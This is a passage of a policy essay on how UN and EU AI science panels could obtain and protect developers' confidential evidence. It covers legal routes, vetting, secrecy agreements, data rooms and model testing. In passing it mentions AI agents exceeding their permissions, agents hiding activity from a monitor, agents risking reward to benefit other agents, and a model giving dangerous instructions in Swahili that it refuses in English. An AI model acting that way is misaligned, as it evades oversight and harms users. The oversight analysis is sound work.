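Bengio, the UN panel's co-chair, also sits on the EU panel. If the Commission made him rapporteur for a task, he might read the records of a safety test that a model had failed. He could use those records only for the purpose the Commission had stated. When the UN panel discussed the same model, he could not mention them, even if his colleagues were about to approve a sentence he knew to be wrong.

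Article 78, the AI Act's general clause on confidentiality, allows the Commission and member states to exchange confidential information with the regulatory authorities of non-EU countries that have signed suitable confidentiality arrangements with them. The UN panel is neither a regulator nor a national body, so the clause doesn't cover it.

The EU could add a clause naming the UN panel as a permitted recipient of developers' confidential material. The clause would have to require the panel to protect the material as strictly as the EU does and to observe the original limits on how it may be used and who may read it. The developer should probably have a chance to object before the EU shares anything. The Commission probably could not make this change by revising the Regulation alone, because the duty of confidentiality is in the Act, which only the European Parliament and the member states'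 governments can amend. The panel would also need secrecy rules of its own. Bank supervisors in different countries already exchange confidential data under written agreements, so there is precedent for this kind of arrangement.

Under a weaker version that needs no new law, the EU panel could examine a developer's evidence and publish an opinion, which the UN panel could cite like any other publication. This fits the UN panel's mandate to synthesise existing research. The UN panel couldn't check the opinion's conclusion, which would rest on what three people had read, but it would still have more information than it has now.

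A treaty would be the most ambitious route. Treaties bind states, so each member would have to pass a law requiring its companies to open their files. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, for example, international inspectors can enter private chemical plants because member states require the owners to admit them. The US Senate agreed to the convention on condition that no sample collected in the United States would go to a laboratory abroad. An AI treaty might attract a similar condition, such as a ban on copying a model's records to a server outside the country. A panel could still work under that condition, but it could do much less if the United States or China had not joined, because a treaty places no duty on the companies of a country that stays out.

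Governments can also make access a condition of a licence or contract. A ministry that buys an AI service could require the supplier to answer the panel's questions in confidence for as long as the contract runs. This needs no new legislation, and the supplier has little ground to object to a term it signed. Contracts may be the only way for countries that host no developer to require access, and they would work better if many of these countries adopted the same clause. But a developer can turn down a small customer. It may also sign through a local subsidiary that doesn't hold the records, so the clause would have to bind the parent company too. A licence to operate is stronger than a contract because the company can't do business without it, but only a government with a large market could attach this condition without driving developers away.

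Onward sharing from the EU seems the most realistic of these routes, because the duty to answer already exists and only the list of recipients would have to change.

### The American objection

In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the UN panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against, according to the Associated Press' *UN approves science panel on AI impact*. The American delegate, Lauren Lovelace, called the panel a significant overreach of the UN's mandate. She said, "We will not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian regimes might influence, and complained that the members had not been selected transparently.

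The American objection about ceding authority over AI is hard to defend as a description of the present panel, which has no such authority. It would fairly describe a panel that could compel OpenAI to produce documents. A legal mandate is therefore open to the objection in a way that voluntary access is not, and advocates of a mandate would be confirming what the United States said it feared.

The United States was also isolated in the vote. Its European allies supported the panel, as did China and Russia, and Washington has no veto over EU law. The AI Act's powers reach any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is headquartered, as The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* points out. In principle, the EU could collect evidence from American developers and pass it to the UN panel without American consent.

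The United States would very likely retaliate. The UN panel includes two Chinese experts and a Russian one, and Washington would see the EU as handing them American companies' secrets. Washington already treats ordinary enforcement as a hostile act. When the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened it with "a very big price" (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The United States might react less strongly if the EU passed on only conclusions, or if it restricted the readers to nationals of countries acceptable to both sides.

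### What a duty adds

The case for a mandate is that developers can be fined for refusing access. A developer that ignores a question from the UN panel loses nothing except perhaps some goodwill, whereas ignoring a binding request from the Commission risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million.

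The disclosure model from the discussion of silence shows why this matters for confidential evidence in particular. Let f be the expected penalty for silence, which is the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it, in the same points as quality and the cost of disclosure c. A company at the threshold t is now indifferent between t − c and t/2 − f, so

t = 2(c − f).

With a cost of 30, an expected penalty of 20 lowers the threshold for answering from 60 to 20, and once the penalty equals the cost, all companies answer. Secrecy removes most of the reputational reward for answering but does not reduce the penalty. If only a share s of the audience learns the named results, the threshold becomes 2(c − f)/s, where c is the cost and f is the expected penalty. With a cost of 10 and a share of one fifth, no company answers voluntarily, but the better half answer if the expected penalty is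 5, and all answer if it is 10.

The value of f depends on whether companies believe the Commission will act. Soares quotes a group of researchers and campaigners who argued, just before the powers took effect, that the regime's credibility depends on using penalties where appropriate. American threats lower f by giving the EU more to lose if it imposes a fine.

A legal duty to answer also makes selective disclosure risky, because the Commission can fine a developer for a misleading or incomplete answer. Voluntary arrangements rarely include such a penalty. A duty protects cooperative companies, since their rivals have to answer too. It also simplifies lawyers' work, because commercial secrecy agreements usually allow disclosures that the law requires.

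Critics of mandates can point out that companies often disclose little more than the law requires. Article 91 lets a company's lawyers supply the information, and a careful lawyer will answer only the exact question asked. An engineer talking freely might mention that the test was badly designed, or that a newer model does much worse. A company that expects demands for its records may also write less down, or skip a test whose result it would rather not report. These problems are the best argument for the AI Office's preference for dialogue, and a global panel with a legal power to require access would probably also do better to keep it in reserve.

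Developers can also choose which jurisdictions' laws they are exposed to, which lawyers call forum shopping. They might release a model late in a strict jurisdiction or not release it there at all. Few will give up the EU's market over a document request, but a small country that made the same request alone might lose access to the model. Legal powers are harder to apply to models that a company uses only internally. The AI Act requires developers to notify the Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, but a company that never offers the model in the EU has a much better argument that the rest of the Act doesn't apply.

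Finally, one country's law may forbid a developer from giving access that another country's law requires. China's Data Security Law of 2021 bars organisations from giving data stored in China to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies without official approval. The AI Office might count as such a body, and it has sent requests to Chinese companies, among others. If the Chinese government withheld approval, a Chinese developer would have to break one law or the other, and might prefer an EU fine to punishment in China. The United States has no equivalent ban on answering the EU's questions about AI, but it could pass one if the answers began reaching a UN panel.

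## Choosing the experts and binding them to secrecy

A developer will want to know who will read its evidence, whether it shares that evidence under a legal duty or by choice. A panel can give all its members access, or have a few of them read the evidence and report to the rest.

### All forty members or a small group

Letting every panel member read the confidential material is fairer, because each can question the evidence and judge the conclusion for themselves. But each extra reader increases the risk of a leak. Suppose each reader has a 1% chance of leaking something, through carelessness or otherwise, and a 30% chance of noticing a serious flaw in the developer's test. If the readers act independently, the chance that at least one of n readers leaks is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, and the chance that at least one notices the flaw is 1 − 0.7ⁿ.

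| Readers | Chance of a leak | Chance that someone notices the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3% | 66% |
| 5 | 5% | 83% |
| 10 | 10% | 97% |
| 40 | 33% | almost 100% |

These percentages are invented, but they show why a small group is attractive. The first few readers catch most of the flaws, while the fortieth still adds about two thirds as much risk as the first. But real readers' mistakes aren't independent. Five specialists with the same training may well miss the same flaw, so the group needs a mix of disciplines and at least one person inclined to doubt the developer.

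The UN panel has a more basic reason not to admit everyone. Four of its 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks* describes one member, Joelle Barral, as an executive at Google DeepMind. OpenAI could hardly let her read its training records, however scrupulous she is, and competition law might forbid it.

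The panel can already set up working groups, so it could have a small group read confidential files without changing its mandate. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed similar working groups for ordinary research. These groups would publish their reports as preliminary drafts, and their findings would feed into the main committee's annual report. A group that had read confidential files could not publish as freely, and even the rest of the panel would see only part of what it had learned.

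If five members read the file, the other 35 have to trust that the five asked for the right records and left out nothing that would have changed the conclusion. They also have to trust the five's interpretation, which is probably harder. The panel's September brief on the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident stated that AI agents "willingly took the risk of getting no reward at all" to benefit other agents. *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026) objects that the agents' messages show only which text was plausible given their training and context, not their motives. Outsiders could have this argument because METR had published an investigation. If five members had read the messages in confidence, the other 35 would have had little basis for disputing the word "willingly".

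The group can make this easier by telling the others what it read, what the developer refused to provide and how confident it is. The majority should also be free to publish a finding and attribute it to the group without endorsing it.

A developer that can veto any of the five experts could exclude every likely critic, but one with no say in the choice may refuse to share its data and models. A reasonable compromise would let the developer object to a candidate for a stated reason, such as paid work for a rival, and let someone else decide whether the objection is valid.

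### Vetting the readers

The UN selected its panel for expertise and for disciplinary, geographic and gender balance. The UN General Assembly also limited each nationality and each affiliation to two members and barred UN employees. These rules make the membership diverse, but they don't cover whether a person can keep a secret. The European Commission set stricter employment rules for the EU panel, whose experts must remain independent of any AI provider. It also reserved 80% of the places for people from the EU or EFTA (Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland).

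Background checks are difficult for an international body. Governments mostly give security clearances to their own citizens, and neither the United States nor China is likely to accept the other's clearances. A UN panel could more realistically verify an expert's identity, employers, funding and record of handling confidential material, although these checks would rarely expose someone a state had recruited.

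Ties to governments can matter as much as ties to companies. When the General Assembly appointed the members, Ukraine's delegate expressed "serious reservations" about the expert nominated by Russia. He said the expert had close links to Russian institutions, including a role managing a leading state-owned bank, according to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. Ukraine is at war with Russia, so it is not neutral, but a developer's security team would probably ask about the same links.

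An expert's nationality can prevent them from getting access even if the developer trusts them. American export rules treat showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's country, and a secrecy agreement doesn't change this. A panel could avoid this problem by choosing only experts whom the developer's government accepts. For an American developer, this would probably exclude the panel's Chinese members, which would give China a good reason to dismiss the finding.

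### A working model in the Digital Services Act

European law already has a procedure for vetting outsiders who want a company's internal data. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 covers online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Its route to non-public data opened on 29 October 2025, when the detailed rules took effect. It works as follows:

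1. A researcher applies to the national regulator in the country where the platform is established. She may also apply through the regulator in her own country, which makes a first assessment.
2. The regulator checks that she belongs to a research organisation, has no commercial interest in the work and has disclosed who funds it. She must need the data to study systemic risks in the EU, and show that she can keep those particular data secure.
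3. If she passes, the regulator makes her a "vetted researcher" for that project and sends the platform a reasoned request.
4. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes. It may do so only if it doesn't have the data, or if access would seriously endanger the security of its service or confidential information such as trade secrets. It must then propose another way to meet the request.
5. The regulator has 15 days to decide.
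6. If the researcher stops meeting the conditions, the regulator can end her access after hearing her side.

Three features would suit a science panel. A regulator rules on objections, so the company cannot choose who reads its files. Each approval covers one project, so an expert with a conflict of interest involving one developer could still read another's files. Vetted researchers must commit to making their results publicly available free of charge, whereas a nondisclosure agreement normally makes confidentiality the default.

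The UN panel has no regulator behind it, so a developer could ignore the ruling. The developer would need to agree in advance to accept the decisions of a neutral officer, perhaps one chosen jointly by the panel and several developers. Panel members who work for technology companies would also fail the test of commercial independence, so they could not join the reading group, though they could still help write the report.

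### The dispute over members' interests

The UN panel's members must keep their disclosures of interest up to date throughout their term. In July 2026, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues complained in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that readers could not see what the members had declared. The preliminary report contained no individual declarations. It named its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but not the amounts or conditions of their funding. Tucker and colleagues said that the panel was asking the public to trust its members simply because they are scientists, but that these omissions were not evidence of capture.

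Tucker and colleagues compared the UN panel with three other bodies. The European Medicines Agency has a searchable database of its experts' declaration-of-interest forms, and the World Health Organization discloses members' interests ahead of meetings and reports. The IPCC keeps individual forms confidential, but a standing committee reviews them. Tucker and colleagues want the UN panel to publish full declarations and set up a similar committee, with rules on when members must step aside. Their article discloses that Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel.

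The United Nations' *FAQ* on the panel says that mandatory disclosure and service in a personal capacity help keep the advice impartial. It adds that the secretariat does not direct the scientific work and that the UN does not review or approve the findings. It does not say whether the disclosures will be published.

*UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 25 September 2026) reported that the panel has close ties to donors who financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. A tie to a company's funder is usually weaker than a job at the company, so its seriousness depends on who has the tie and how large it is. Published declarations would have let readers judge this.

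There is a fair case for keeping the forms private. The United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates* describes membership as unpaid, and volunteers may not want their finances online. The IPCC also shows that a respected panel can keep such forms private. But the resolution doesn't specify who should review the UN panel's forms or what should happen when a member has a conflict. The Council on Foreign Relations attributes such gaps to negotiations in which governments could not agree on detailed principles and left open how the panel would get its rules of procedure.

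The gap matters more when the evidence is secret. The InterAcademy Partnership's *IAP Policy on Conflicts of Interest* warns that allegations of bias can undermine a report even when the panel is fully competent. Readers who suspect bias can't check a confidential file, so the panel should at least publish the declarations of interests of the few members who read it. It could be easier to get five members to agree to publication than forty.

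### What the secrecy agreement has to settle

The clause that defines confidential information matters most. Company lawyers often draft it to cover everything the expert sees. A panel should ask the developer to mark each document as a trade secret or as hazardous and to give a reason. The definition should exclude anything already public, anything the expert already knew and anything she later learns elsewhere.

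If this clause is worded too broadly, it can stop an expert from publishing her own research. Suppose she reads in a developer's documents that it tested its model's safeguards only in English. Her agreement covers the documents and "any conclusion derived from them". A month later she tries the public version of the model in Swahili and finds that it gives dangerous instructions it refuses to give in English. Anyone with an account could have found this, and it matters to governments in East Africa. But she thought of the experiment because of what she had read, so the developer can argue that her conclusion derives from its documents, even though a colleague who never signed the agreement could publish the same result.

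The agreement should instead let experts report whatever they can establish from public sources, once the developer has had a short time to fix the problem. The exact prompts could stay secret for longer.

The duration of the experts' duty of confidentiality should depend on the kind of secret. Three to five years may be enough for most commercial information, although developers will want core secrets protected for as long as they stay secret. A method for defeating safeguards should stay confidential until it no longer works on any model in use. These periods may run past early 2029, when the terms of the UN panel's current members end, so the duty has to continue after members leave the panel.

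The clause on permitted uses will normally let the expert use the material only for the panel's assessment. It should cover the whole assessment rather than a single question, so that she is free to report an unexpected danger. An EU rapporteur may not have that freedom. Developers will also want to stop her from using the material in her own research or consulting. That is reasonable for a training recipe, but a ban on working in the same field would drive away the people best able to understand the material.

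Most agreements require the expert to return or destroy her notes. It would be better for the panel's secretariat to keep one sealed copy in case of a dispute, and to record everyone who opens it.

Penalties are awkward because the experts are volunteers. The threat of damages they could never pay would deter careful people at least as much as careless ones. Personal liability could be limited to deliberate breaches, with immediate loss of access for other breaches. The General Assembly's resolution has no procedure for removing a member, so the panel may be able to expel someone from the reading group but not from the panel itself.

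The agreement also needs exceptions for imminent danger and suspected crimes. The first should let an expert warn a named safety institute after giving the developer a deadline measured in days. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 already protects people who report suspected crimes in confidence to a government official or a lawyer. But many dangerous decisions about AI are legal, so the exception for crime can't replace the one for danger.

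The exception for dissent is the easiest to forget. A reader should always be free to say that she saw the evidence and disagrees with the panel's conclusion, even if confidentiality prevents her from explaining why. The agreement should also not ban her from criticising the company. In 2024 OpenAI released former employees from such a ban in their exit agreements.

### Whether a company could enforce it

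If a member breaks the agreement and the developer sues, the Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations (1946) may well stop the case. Section 22 gives immunity "from legal process of every kind" to "experts performing missions" for the UN, covering what they say, write or do in the course of the mission. This immunity continues after the mission ends. It would block an order to stop publication as well as a claim for damages.

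The General Assembly's resolution doesn't state whether panel members have this status, but they probably do. The International Court of Justice advised in 1989 that section 22 covers anyone outside the UN's staff to whom the UN has entrusted a mission, with or without a contract or salary. The Assembly appointed the panel's members and gave them reports to write, which looks very much like a mission.

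A second case before the court is closer to a developer's problem. Malaysian companies sued Param Cumaraswamy, a UN expert on judicial independence, for defamation after he gave an interview to a magazine. The court advised in 1999 that he was immune, and that national courts may depart from the Secretary-General's view of what belongs to a mission only for the most compelling reasons. A panel member who revealed a trade secret in the panel's report would therefore be well protected from a lawsuit, but one who sold it to a rival would not be, because selling secrets is not part of the mission. The position of the expert who published her Swahili result under her own name might be less clear, and the Secretary-General's view would carry great weight.

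The developer would still have some options:

- It could ask the Secretary-General to waive the immunity. Section 23 obliges him to do so if he believes that immunity would impede justice and that a waiver would not harm the UN's interests. The expert has no say, and nor does the developer.
- It could bring a claim against the UN itself. National courts can't hear one unless the UN agrees, but section 29 requires the UN to provide a way of settling disputes over its contracts. A developer should therefore insist that the UN sign the secrecy agreement alongside the expert, with a clause that sends disputes to arbitration.
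- It could sue whoever received the secret. A competitor or a newspaper has no UN immunity, though a newspaper may have other defences.
- It could stop sharing, which needs no court and would probably worry the panel most.

Section 4 of the same convention makes all documents held by the UN inviolable wherever they are, and section 22 also protects an expert's papers. Someone suing a developer should therefore not be able to subpoena the panel's copy or the reader's notes, which removes much of the developer's legal risk in letting a second party hold the evidence. This protection applies only if the UN or its experts on mission keep the papers, so a member who stored notes on a university server would weaken it.

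The International AI Safety Report, by contrast, is written by experts who don't work for the UN and have no immunity under the convention, so a developer could sue them like any other party to a contract. This makes their promises easier to enforce, but an academic could have to pay to defend a lawsuit from a very large company over one disputed sentence, unless a government agrees to cover the cost.

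## Secure data rooms for documents, logs and code

A secure data room is a physical or virtual place where experts can read and analyse evidence but cannot take it away. An expert who leaves with one approved page of notes has far fewer ways to break a secrecy agreement than one who has the files on her laptop. Charnock and colleagues note that other industries routinely use on-site review rooms, and they list visitor escorts and file-access logs among the possible safeguards. The rules of the two AI panels don't provide for such a room, so the evidence on how well one works comes from elsewhere.

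### A request from start to finish

The panel might want to know how often a developer's AI agents exceeded their permissions in internal tests last year, and how long staff took to notice.

The panel first writes down its question. If it asks about "security incidents", the company's lawyers may leave out every case that engineers filed as a software bug. If it asks for all agent logs, it will get more than a small group could read in a year. A member with a commercial interest could also add a question that has little to do with safety.

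The developer then lists what it holds on the subject, such as incident reports, agents' logs and the code of its monitoring software. A dishonest developer would probably cheat at this step, because nobody outside the company knows what an honest list would contain. Honest mistakes are also likely in a large company where each team keeps its own records.

A neutral operator loads the listed files onto machines that the developer doesn't control. *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (Harrington and Vermeulen, 2024) found that developers controlled researchers' access and could favour research that threatened them less commercially. It recommended an independently mediated access programme for researchers. As each file leaves the developer, the operator can record its digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Comparing fingerprints later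 would reveal tampering in the data room, but not edits that the developer made beforehand. The operator could also lose data or be lenient towards whoever pays for the room.

The expert works on a locked machine with no internet connection and leaves her phone outside. She could still memorise a detail and pass it on. The developer could cheat too, by monitoring her searches to learn what the panel suspects. The operator should therefore keep her search history from the developer.

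Finally, a checker reads the panel member's notes and decides what may leave the room. A checker who works for the developer may hold back a sentence because it is embarrassing, and a careless checker may let a line of attack code through. It would help to limit the checker's objections to fixed grounds, such as a trade secret or a hazard, and to let the panel appeal to someone else.

### The Five Safes

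Britain's Office for National Statistics developed the Five Safes framework for secure data rooms in the early 2000s, when researchers wanted to use its confidential survey records. Statistics offices in several countries now use it. The framework breaks the decision to grant access into five questions, which also apply, roughly, to an AI developer's incident logs.

| | Question in official statistics | Answer for incident logs |
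|---|---|---|
| Safe projects | Is this a proper use of the data? | The question concerns safety, and a summary would not answer it |
| Safe people | Will the researchers follow the rules? | No reader has ties to a rival, and at least one knows how to interpret agents' logs |
| Safe settings | Does the place prevent misuse? | The machines are offline and a neutral operator runs them |
| Safe data | How much could the records reveal? | Software removes passwords and users' names, and fewer readers see working attack code |
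| Safe outputs | Could the results identify anyone? | A checker clears counts and descriptions but holds back quotations that would help an attacker |

Strict controls on who can see the data and where they see it allow looser controls on the data itself. A statistics office can give trained researchers in a locked room much more detailed records than it could put online. Similarly, a developer that trusts the room and its readers should remove less from its logs, because removing too much can make them useless for analysis. If software replaces every agent's name with the same black bar, the expert can't tell whether one agent sent forty messages or forty agents sent one each. Replacing each name with its own consistent code avoids this.

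The panel's outputs would be harder to check than statistical ones. Statisticians mostly take tables out of a secure data room, and there are established rules for small groups in tables. The panel's experts would take out judgements about text. Governments need findings such as "The agents hid their activity from the monitor", but an extra clause explaining how the agents did it could help others do the same.

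The framework also rests on the assumption that the data's owner has little stake in what researchers find, which is true of a statistics office and its surveys but not of a developer. The Five Safes therefore do not include a question about whether the owner has held anything back.

### The inspection of OpenAI's training data

Copyright lawsuits have already let outside experts inspect a developer's data in person. Law360's *Order Lays Out Security Details For ChatGPT Discovery* (2024) reported that authors suing OpenAI in California agreed with the company on terms for inspecting its training datasets, and that a magistrate judge adopted them. The inspectors would work at OpenAI's San Francisco office on a computer without network access. Advanced Television's *OpenAI has to open training data* (2024) reported that they had to show identification and sign a visitor's log and a nondisclosure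 agreement. They could take notes by hand or on a separate computer, but could not copy training data into their notes.

The New York Times and other publishers suing OpenAI in New York agreed a similar protocol on 4 October 2024. The arrangement, which the court called a "sandbox", also let the publishers examine ChatGPT's source code, but only in a secure room with no internet connection, according to Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025).

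The publishers told the court that they had nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week. They said OpenAI refused to install some of the software they had sent in advance and shut down searches that were still running. In a letter to the judge, quoted in MediaPost's *AI Data Wipe*, they said that on 14 November OpenAI's engineers erased all of their programs and search results on one of the two virtual machines set aside for them.

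OpenAI disputes this in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*. It says the Times had asked for a change to the machine's setup, and that this change wiped the folder structure on a temporary drive that the Times was wrongly using to store its searches. It adds that "no actual data was lost" and that the Times only had to run its searches again.

The two accounts are fairly similar. The training data survived, and the inspectors had to repeat at least some of their work. Whoever was at fault, an ordinary technical mishap led to an accusation of destroying evidence because the company under inspection also ran the machines. A neutral operator who made daily backups would have prevented most of the damage. The publishers say they then spent another three months negotiating over searches that OpenAI would run itself.

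### Huawei's source code

The UK has longer experience with a data room for source code. It opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in 2010 to examine equipment that the Chinese company Huawei was selling to British phone networks. The centre is in Banbury and belongs to an indirect subsidiary of Huawei, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board Annual Report* (2021). Huawei funds it, but its staff are security experts independent of the company, according to Capacity Media's *UK security report identifies Huawei shortcomings in network systems*. They generally need Developed Vetting, a very thorough British security clearance. The oversight board, chaired by the head of the government's National Cyber Security Centre, published its conclusions every year but not the code.

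Those conclusions became harsher. In its *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2016 Annual Report* (2016), the HCSEC Oversight Board was satisfied that the centre's work had "sufficiently mitigated" the risks to national security. Two years later, in its *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2017 Annual Report*, which covers 2017–18, it could offer "only limited assurance". The 2019 report again criticised Huawei's engineering but did not blame the Chinese state for the defects, according to Li and Soo. An inspection can evidently reach public conclusions against the company that owns the evidence and pays for the work. Ernst & Young audited the centre's independence from Huawei's headquarters and found no major concern, according to Digital Watch's *UK Huawei Oversight Board issues annual report*.

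The centre's most useful lesson for an AI panel is that staff can read code for months without knowing whether anyone is using it. To confirm that the code in Banbury was the code in Britain's networks, the examiners had to build working software from it and get the same result as the version Huawei shipped. They had managed this for only one of four products they studied in depth, and they needed help from Huawei's engineers to do it. In 2019, according to BetaNews, the board's advisers still saw no "end-to-end integrity" in the products Huawei delivered.

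An AI developer's test records could have a similar gap, because a company may test one version of a model and release another. Each record should include a fingerprint of the tested model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), so that somebody can compare it with the released model's.

Cleared government staff also attract suspicion. In The Shape of Code's *The 2019 Huawei cyber security evaluation report* (2019), a blogger asked why anyone needed such high clearance to read Huawei's code, and wondered whether the spy agency GCHQ was using the centre to find flaws it could exploit. He offered no proof, but a developer's security team might well ask the same about a data room run by a single government.

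### Sending a query instead of a person

In remote analysis, an expert analyses a developer's data without seeing it. The developer gives her an artificial dataset with the same structure as the real one. She writes a program, tests it on the artificial data and sends it to the developer, whose staff inspect it and run it on the real logs. She receives only the result, after a checker has approved it. The nonprofit OpenMined makes open-source software for remote analysis.

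This way, no one has to travel, and personal data and attack code stay where they are. But two results that are harmless on their own can reveal a secret when combined. Suppose the expert learns that staff took an average of 50 hours to notice each of 20 incidents. She then asks for the average without the March incident, and it is 40 hours. The March incident must have taken (20 × 50) − (19 × 40) = 240 hours to notice. The checker therefore has to compare each query with all the earlier ones.

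The expert also has to trust the developer to run her program properly. A secure enclave, a sealed part of a processor, can reduce the need for this trust. It runs an agreed program on data that the machine's operator cannot read, and issues a signed record of which program ran. Charnock and colleagues expect that such tools will have to become more efficient at large computations and easier to operate before anyone can rely on them at scale. All parties have to be online at the same time, and an enclave cannot detect whether the developer has left out some logs.

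A court has considered a similar method. The publishers wanted a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations, with personal details removed. OpenAI (2025) proposed in a letter to the court to pick out the potentially relevant conversations instead, partly through n-gram matching, which looks for runs of identical words. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over the whole sample, and a district judge upheld her order, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms* (2026).

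A panel has no such right to the evidence, but it would face the same practical difficulty. A word search finds an article that the model copied exactly but misses a close paraphrase. Similarly, a panel that searched agents' logs for "password" would miss an agent that wrote "login key". To find out how much a search misses, someone has to read a random sample of the logs it didn't return. If a developer accepts remote queries but refuses to provide such a sample, the panel has to assume that the searches work.

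### What the developer left out

A data room shows only what somebody put in it. A company could give an expert full access to 180 harmless incident reports and keep 20 serious ones elsewhere, and she would leave more confident than before but with a less accurate view of the company's incidents.

In the Times lawsuit, OpenAI told the court in September 2024 that it had no tools to search its training datasets efficiently. The News Plaintiffs (2026) allege in a motion for sanctions that it had built such tools and also held 78 million ChatGPT conversations with personal details already removed. OpenAI replied in August 2026 that the publishers were relying on routine practices in hard-fought cases and mischaracterising events, according to Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs’ Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026).

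The publishers had asked for those conversations in June 2025, and OpenAI opposed the request. In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). Two months later OpenAI told the publishers that the 78 million conversations had been on the inspection machine since April 2025. If so, the inspectors had had access to the evidence for a year without knowing what it was.

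An index of holdings, with a plain description of each file, would have prevented at least that, though compiling one can be a lot of work. Ryder (2024) said in a sworn statement for OpenAI in a parallel case that collecting useful information on every version of its models would take "months if not years". Most versions never become part of a product, so a panel could ask for full entries only on released models and those the company uses internally.

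An index of current files also misses whatever the company has deleted. In about mid-2022, more than a year before the Authors Guild sued, OpenAI deleted two datasets of books it had used to train GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, according to its lawyers (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *OpenAI's proposed reply reveals more on Books 1, 2 datasets*, 2025). The index should therefore also list deleted material, with the date and reason for each deletion. A panel would have to take the stated reason on trust, whereas Wang could order OpenAI to hand over internal messages about its deletion of material from Library Genesis, an online library of pirated books (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Must Produce Slack Messages About IP Risks, Data Deletion*, 2025).

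Sampling tests whether the files match the index. If a share p of the entries have missing or altered files and the expert requests n entries at random, her chance of selecting at least one of them is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If 5% of the files are bad, 60 requests give her a 95% chance. If 1% are bad, she needs about 300 requests for the same chance. But an incident left off the index cannot be selected.

The developer also has to deliver the expert's sample intact. According to the publishers, OpenAI replaced more than a million of the 20 million conversations because it had deleted the originals, and another 731,402 because of a processing error. It then delivered the sample with over 19 billion redactions, roughly a thousand per conversation, and Wang called the result unusable. OpenAI supplied a less redacted version in January 2026, a week before the deadline for gathering evidence. A panel should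 ask the developer to freeze its files before the expert draws the sample.

Staff may know of incidents that are not on the index, so a panel can use their recollections to estimate roughly how many are missing. Suppose the index lists 200 incidents, and ten engineers who haven't seen it recall 40 between them, of which 30 are on it. The index then seems to hold three quarters of the total, which would be about 200 ÷ 0.75 = 267. Ecologists estimate fish populations in a similar way. The estimate will be too low if the incidents people remember best are also the most likely to be indexed, which seems probable.

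Interviews can fail if the company picks who attends. In January 2026 OpenAI sent an engineer to testify on its behalf about Project Giraffe, its work on stopping models from repeating protected text. According to Wang's *Opinion & Order Re: Monaco Deposition* (2026), the engineer had prepared for two to five hours and had spoken only to his lawyers. He said "don't know" more than 40 times, and OpenAI's lawyer objected more than 200 times. Wang found him insufficiently prepared and allowed another three and a half hours of questioning. The publishers say they learned about the search tools in that second session. A panel couldn't order a second session, so it should choose the interviewees itself, starting with the engineers who handled the incidents.

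A signed statement of completeness makes a named person answerable for the list, but it is only as reliable as that person's knowledge. Ryder limited one of his claims about training data to his "knowledge and belief". This is normal and honest, but a sincere statement can still be wrong. A witness who knowingly swears to something false in an American court risks prosecution, and the EU can fine a developer for a misleading answer. A UN panel would have to write a penalty into its agreement with the developer, such as a public correction that names the company. The signatory should also describe the search, including which teams they asked, which systems they searched and what they chose to leave out. The panel could publish that description even if every file stays secret.

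## Testing unreleased models on the terms given to safety institutes

A panel that can't be sure it has seen every document could also learn about a model by testing it. A few outside organizations already test models before release, mainly the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). A panel could ask developers for similar terms.

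### How an institute gets a model

Both institutes depend on voluntary agreements. On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic, which had worked with CAISI since 2024, had renegotiated their agreements, and that CAISI's agreements now covered all five major American developers. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reported that AISI also has voluntary agreements with major developers.

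Testers usually query the model through an API, which keeps its weights on the developer's servers. A public model refuses many dangerous requests because of its training, and separate filters called classifiers block others, so testing that version measures the safeguards and the model's abilities together. NIST says that developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards, and that the agreements allow testing in classified environments. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased.

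Testers often get less than the 20 working days that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats as the minimum for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues write that even with three weeks, testers usually can't design new tests or rerun failed ones, so they tend to find only the obvious problems.

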